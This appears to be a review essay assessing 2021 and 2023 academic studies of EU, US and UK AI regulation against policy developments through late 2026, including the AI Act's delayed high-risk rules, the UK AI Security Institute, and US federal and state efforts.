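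Roberts and colleagues judged the US mainly on laws and policies already in place, but they credited the EU for the AI Act when it was only a proposal. They should arguably have considered bills before Congress as well, although a Commission proposal is much more likely to become law than a typical bill. This does not overturn their verdict, because the GDPR was already in force and the US had no federal equivalent. But they should have claimed less for the AI Act, which passed only in 2024, with many changes.

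Floridi was partly assessing his own work, which is a further reason for caution. According to the footnotes, he sat on the High-Level Expert Group and took part in the meeting at which 25 European countries agreed to cooperate on AI. He and his co-authors call the ethical requirements of the group and the draft Act "a marked improvement", and they treat human-centric, trustworthy AI as the value that anchors the EU's vision. But they report that some members of the group found the guidelines vague and that critics blamed industry's influence. Their verdict also depends more on the AI Act, which the Commission wrote, than on the guidelines.

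Taddeo disclosed that she was non-executive president of the board of Noovle, an Italian cloud computing company. This role is relevant to the article's minor recommendation that Europe promote its own cloud industry.

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, dispute the assumption, which Roberts and colleagues share with many scholars, that the EU regulates AI mainly to protect rights. They argue that the EU's real aims are to manage risk and keep a union of many states stable, and that the language of rights gives these aims legitimacy. Gikay (2022) reports a related criticism that the draft Act's risk-based approach failed to put fundamental rights first.

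This may not weaken the verdict much, because a ban on social scoring protects people whatever its drafters' motives were. Mei and Sag have a stronger point about misinformation. They argue that the US has the more rights-centred system in this area, because the First Amendment protects a great deal of false speech from regulation. Ethical pluralism should leave room for a society that gives free speech this priority, but Roberts and colleagues do not discuss the issue.

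Few people seem to have criticised the article directly. Pedeferri (2021) notes in *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that the article does not discuss independent audits of AI systems. That is a fair complaint, since Roberts and colleagues object to companies checking their own high-risk systems but do not say who should check them instead.

### A comparison without a ranking

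In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (2021), Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues used a more systematic method. They collected 49 AI policy documents published in the EU and the US from 2016 to 2018 by governments, international organisations, think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups. They published their inclusion criteria, and six people coded the relevant passages and met regularly to compare results. They wanted to know what problems the documents identified and what solutions they proposed.

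They found a common narrative in the documents: a few large companies dominate AI, so the state and the public should play a more active part. They also found little in the documents about the risk that vested interests would capture public consultations. They did not rank the EU against the US.

Roberts and colleagues do not explain how they selected their documents, so it is harder to check whether a different selection would have changed their conclusions. But they follow policy up to 2021 and make ethical judgements that Ulnicane and colleagues did not attempt.

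Roberts and colleagues raise the charge of ethics washing against American self-regulation. But Ulnicane and colleagues, who describe the EU's expert group as largely dominated by industry, report that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had sat on the group, made the same charge against its guidelines.

Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, found that AI policy documents combine the goals of economic growth and solving social problems. The policies that Roberts and colleagues describe fit this pattern. The first of the Commission's three priorities in 2018 was industrial capacity, and the American principles of 2020 included fairness and non-discrimination. The EU and US approaches therefore differ in emphasis, with the EU giving more weight to citizens and the US to competitiveness.

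## The 2023 study of the UK, and policy in all three places since

The 2021 article left out the UK, but Roberts, Taddeo and Floridi returned to it two years later with three other co-authors. On 29 March 2023 the British government published a white paper on regulating AI. That May Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, assessed it against two of the government's own ambitions:

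1. To have the "most trusted and pro-innovation" system of AI governance in the world.
2. To lead the international conversation on AI governance.

Using the government's own tests reduces the problem with the 2021 ranking, which rested partly on the authors' own ethical perspectives, but doesn't remove it, because they still had to interpret the tests. They took the first to mean that AI should be ethically permissible, preserve fundamental rights and do limited harm, and the second to mean international influence, for example through British initiatives that other countries copy.

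### The sector-led approach and its strengths

The white paper kept the UK's sector-led approach, in which existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields. The government had chosen this approach in 2018, when it agreed with a House of Lords committee that a blanket AI law would be inappropriate. The white paper added five principles for every regulator to apply: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress.

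Regulators got no new powers. Ministers expected to require them by law to have "due regard" to the principles later, but feared that doing so too early would hurt innovation. Meanwhile, new teams in central government would monitor risks and help regulators coordinate.

Roberts and colleagues saw advantages in this approach. Regulators can fit the rules to the context, giving more scrutiny to a system that helps doctors make high-risk decisions than to one that manages a supply chain. They can also issue guidance without waiting for Parliament, as the College of Policing did on live facial recognition. The EU, by contrast, was rewriting its draft AI Act to deal with large language models. But Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that guidance protects people only as well as the legislation behind it.

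Taddeo and her colleagues singled out two British initiatives. One was AI assurance, which means checking that a system is lawful, is ethical or works as claimed. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had published a plan for a market in such checks, while the EU had given less thought to who would carry out its audits. They warned that companies could use audits for ethics washing if standards were weak, and that the British market was probably too small to sustain the industry alone.

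The other was the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with real data. The UK's financial regulator launched one in 2015, and the data protection regulator later ran its own. Sandboxes spread around the world and into the EU's draft AI Act, so they are the authors' best evidence that the UK could pass the second test.

### Why the authors expected trouble

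The authors' main worry was deregulation. They argued that weak oversight would cause scandals, reduce trust and make companies hesitate to use AI, so it would fail even as a way to promote innovation. They gave three examples:

- A data protection bill would have required government approval for the data protection regulator's codes of practice.
- The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had lost its promised independence.
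- The Digital Markets Unit, set up in 2021 to deal with dominant technology companies, still had no legal powers.

Two of these examples are now out of date. Parliament gave the Digital Markets Unit its powers in 2024, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left out the approval requirement. The authors also expected the government to repeal or amend about 4,000 pieces of EU-derived law, perhaps by the end of 2023. But 16 days before the article appeared, ministers had replaced that plan with a list of about 600 laws.

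Their warning about general-purpose AI has held up better. The same image recognition system might detect potholes in one setting and skin cancer in another, so several regulators are responsible for it. Those regulators could interpret the principles differently, and companies could look for the most lenient one. The authors doubted that even a well-funded central team could coordinate the regulators.

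They also worried about devolution, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control some policy areas that AI affects, such as health care and education. Scotland had also published its own AI strategy six months before the UK did. It is still unclear whether the worry was justified, because neither Westminster nor the Scottish Parliament has passed a general AI law that could start a dispute.

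Finally, they thought EU decisions would limit the UK's freedom. The EU could stop personal data from flowing freely to the UK if British protections became too weak, and parts of the AI Act might apply in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit trade arrangements. The Brussels Effect could also make looser British rules largely irrelevant. These pressures could make the UK a "reluctant follower" in AI governance even though it wanted to lead.

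The first remedy they proposed was to put the five principles into statute immediately. They said this would give regulators "enhanced powers", but that seems too optimistic. A duty to have regard to a principle requires a regulator to consider it, but doesn't by itself let the regulator inspect a model or stop its release.

### The UK since 2023

Parliament has not put the principles into statute. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

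The committee identified ten gaps. For example, the government has no legal right to test a model before release and no power to stop a deployment, and developers have no general duty to report serious incidents. These findings support the 2023 warning about general-purpose AI, but the proposed remedy, a statutory duty on regulators, would not have closed any of these three gaps.

Roberts and colleagues did not anticipate the UK's most important step. In November 2023 the government founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that in the institute's tests, the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled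 every five months since late 2024.

The institute is not a regulator, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that this does not guarantee access to new models, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

Ministers have started to talk more about legislation. In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposed to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, to help protect services such as hospitals from AI systems that evade human control. It also said the government would look at how to report serious incidents and near misses, but it did not include a general AI bill. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*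 that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

The "reluctant follower" prediction therefore now only partly holds. The US, Japan and other countries founded similar institutes, which is the kind of influence Taddeo and colleagues were looking for. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping the UK in touch with the US and China. In legislation, though, the UK has neither led nor followed the EU.

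EU decisions still matter to the UK. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *EM on proposal to amend EU regulations on AI rules (COM(2025)836)* (2026), a memorandum that ministers submitted in January 2026, covers the EU's plans to change the AI Act. But the data dispute that the authors feared has not happened, as the European Commission renewed its approval of British data protection in December 2025.

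### The AI Act as adopted and amended

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, filled some of the gaps that Roberts and colleagues had found in 2021, such as the neglect of systemic risk. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which means the risk that harm from the most capable models could spread widely through the economy or society. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

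These rules would not have dealt with the 2021 paper's example, recommender systems that polarise public debate. The EU covered that in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections. The paper's criticism was fair at the time, but these two laws have made it largely out of date. The AI Act also makes providers of general-purpose models document their energy use, which partly answers the complaint about emissions.

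The military gap remains, since the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion exists partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states.

The authors' most important prediction, that the Act would provide robust enforcement for high-risk uses, cannot yet be judged because the EU has postponed the rules. Its institutions reached a provisional deal in May 2026. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

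| Rules | Date under the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes child abuse images or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

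The European Union attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and to national enforcement authorities that were also behind schedule. Roberts and colleagues had been right to see the Act's reliance on standards bodies as a weakness, but the lateness that held up the Act was a more basic problem than the one they described.

The delay will have effects even after the rules begin, because high-risk systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then can keep selling identical ones. The Omnibus also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but it was not only deregulation, since it added the ban on abusive images.

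### Federal policy in the US

In 2021 Roberts and colleagues called the American approach laissez-faire. President Joe Biden moved away from it in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. But as the Hertie School observed, he used an order instead of a comprehensive national law, so his successor could easily undo it. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

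Trump then turned against state regulation. In December 2025, he issued Executive Order 14365, directing the Department of Justice to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, as described in Control Risks' *AI visions in 2026* (2026). The order itself cannot override those laws without a court ruling or an act of Congress, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

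Members of Congress have kept trying to override state AI laws. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a House bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft has become law.

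Trump's position changed during the autumn. In September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the US far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

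The 2021 description of federal policy has therefore proved accurate, except under Biden. The policy may not last. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### State laws and the contrast with the EU

State governments have been much more active, introducing nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacting 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent third-party audits of AI developers' safety practices. The EU's draft Act did not require this kind of outside check for most high-risk systems.

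*A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the 2021 verdict. It compares how the EU and the US habitually make policy and regulate. It finds that the EU tries to anticipate risks with a comprehensive set of rules, which makes it hard to adapt, while American lawmakers wait until a specific risk is clear or act sector by sector. It concludes that the American approach is stricter in practice, including where the public interest is concerned, because it is easier to enforce.

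They also see a benefit in the patchwork of state laws, because states can copy what works elsewhere. Roberts and colleagues had treated the patchwork as a failure that left some citizens unprotected. Both views can be right, because residents of a state without an AI law gain little from another state's good law until their own state copies it.

Harcourt and colleagues undermine the prediction that the AI Act would strengthen the EU's lead by making its aims enforceable, but they do not overturn the 2021 conclusion about the two governments' aims, because a government can have better aims and worse enforcement. Their case for the US also depends on state laws surviving attempts in Washington to override them.

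US states have also complicated the Brussels Effect. California hosts most of the leading AI companies, so its laws can shape a system from the start, while few companies can ignore the European market. *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory 'sandwich'* (Bertuzzi and Miller, 2026) describes developers as caught between California's rules and the EU's.

### Export controls and the Chinese models

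In 2021 Roberts and colleagues doubted that export controls would secure a lasting American lead. The US has relied on them much more heavily since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

American companies still had the best models in December 2026, but the best Chinese ones were only some months behind. The Chinese company Moonshot had the leading model among those whose weights anyone can download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

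That small gap supports the authors' doubt, but it doesn't show that the controls failed, because without them Chinese companies might have caught up. These companies had also got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

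Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. If they are right, Chinese companies still depend on American chips, and the controls can slow them down. It is therefore still unclear whether the authors' doubt was justified.

### Transatlantic relations

The prediction that deep transatlantic cooperation was unlikely at first seemed too pessimistic. In June 2021, weeks after Roberts and colleagues submitted their article, the EU and the US launched the Trade and Technology Council, which later produced a joint plan for measuring AI risks. The 2023 team thought the Brussels Effect might become a "Transatlantic effect", with the EU and the US setting rules that British companies would have to follow.

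That has not happened. The council's last known ministerial meeting was in April 2024. Since then, US tariff threats and pressure to change EU technology laws have strained relations, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*. Taddeo and colleagues predicted this conflict between digital sovereignty and American trade interests, and so far they have been right.

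On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also signed. The US, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

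By then Taddeo and Floridi had also become more cautious about what international institutions could achieve. In *Global AI governance* (2024), written with Roberts and Emmie Hine, they argued that competition between states and disagreement over priorities made it hard to create ambitious new bodies. In the first article they had proposed a new permanent council, but they now preferred to strengthen existing institutions and coordinate them better.
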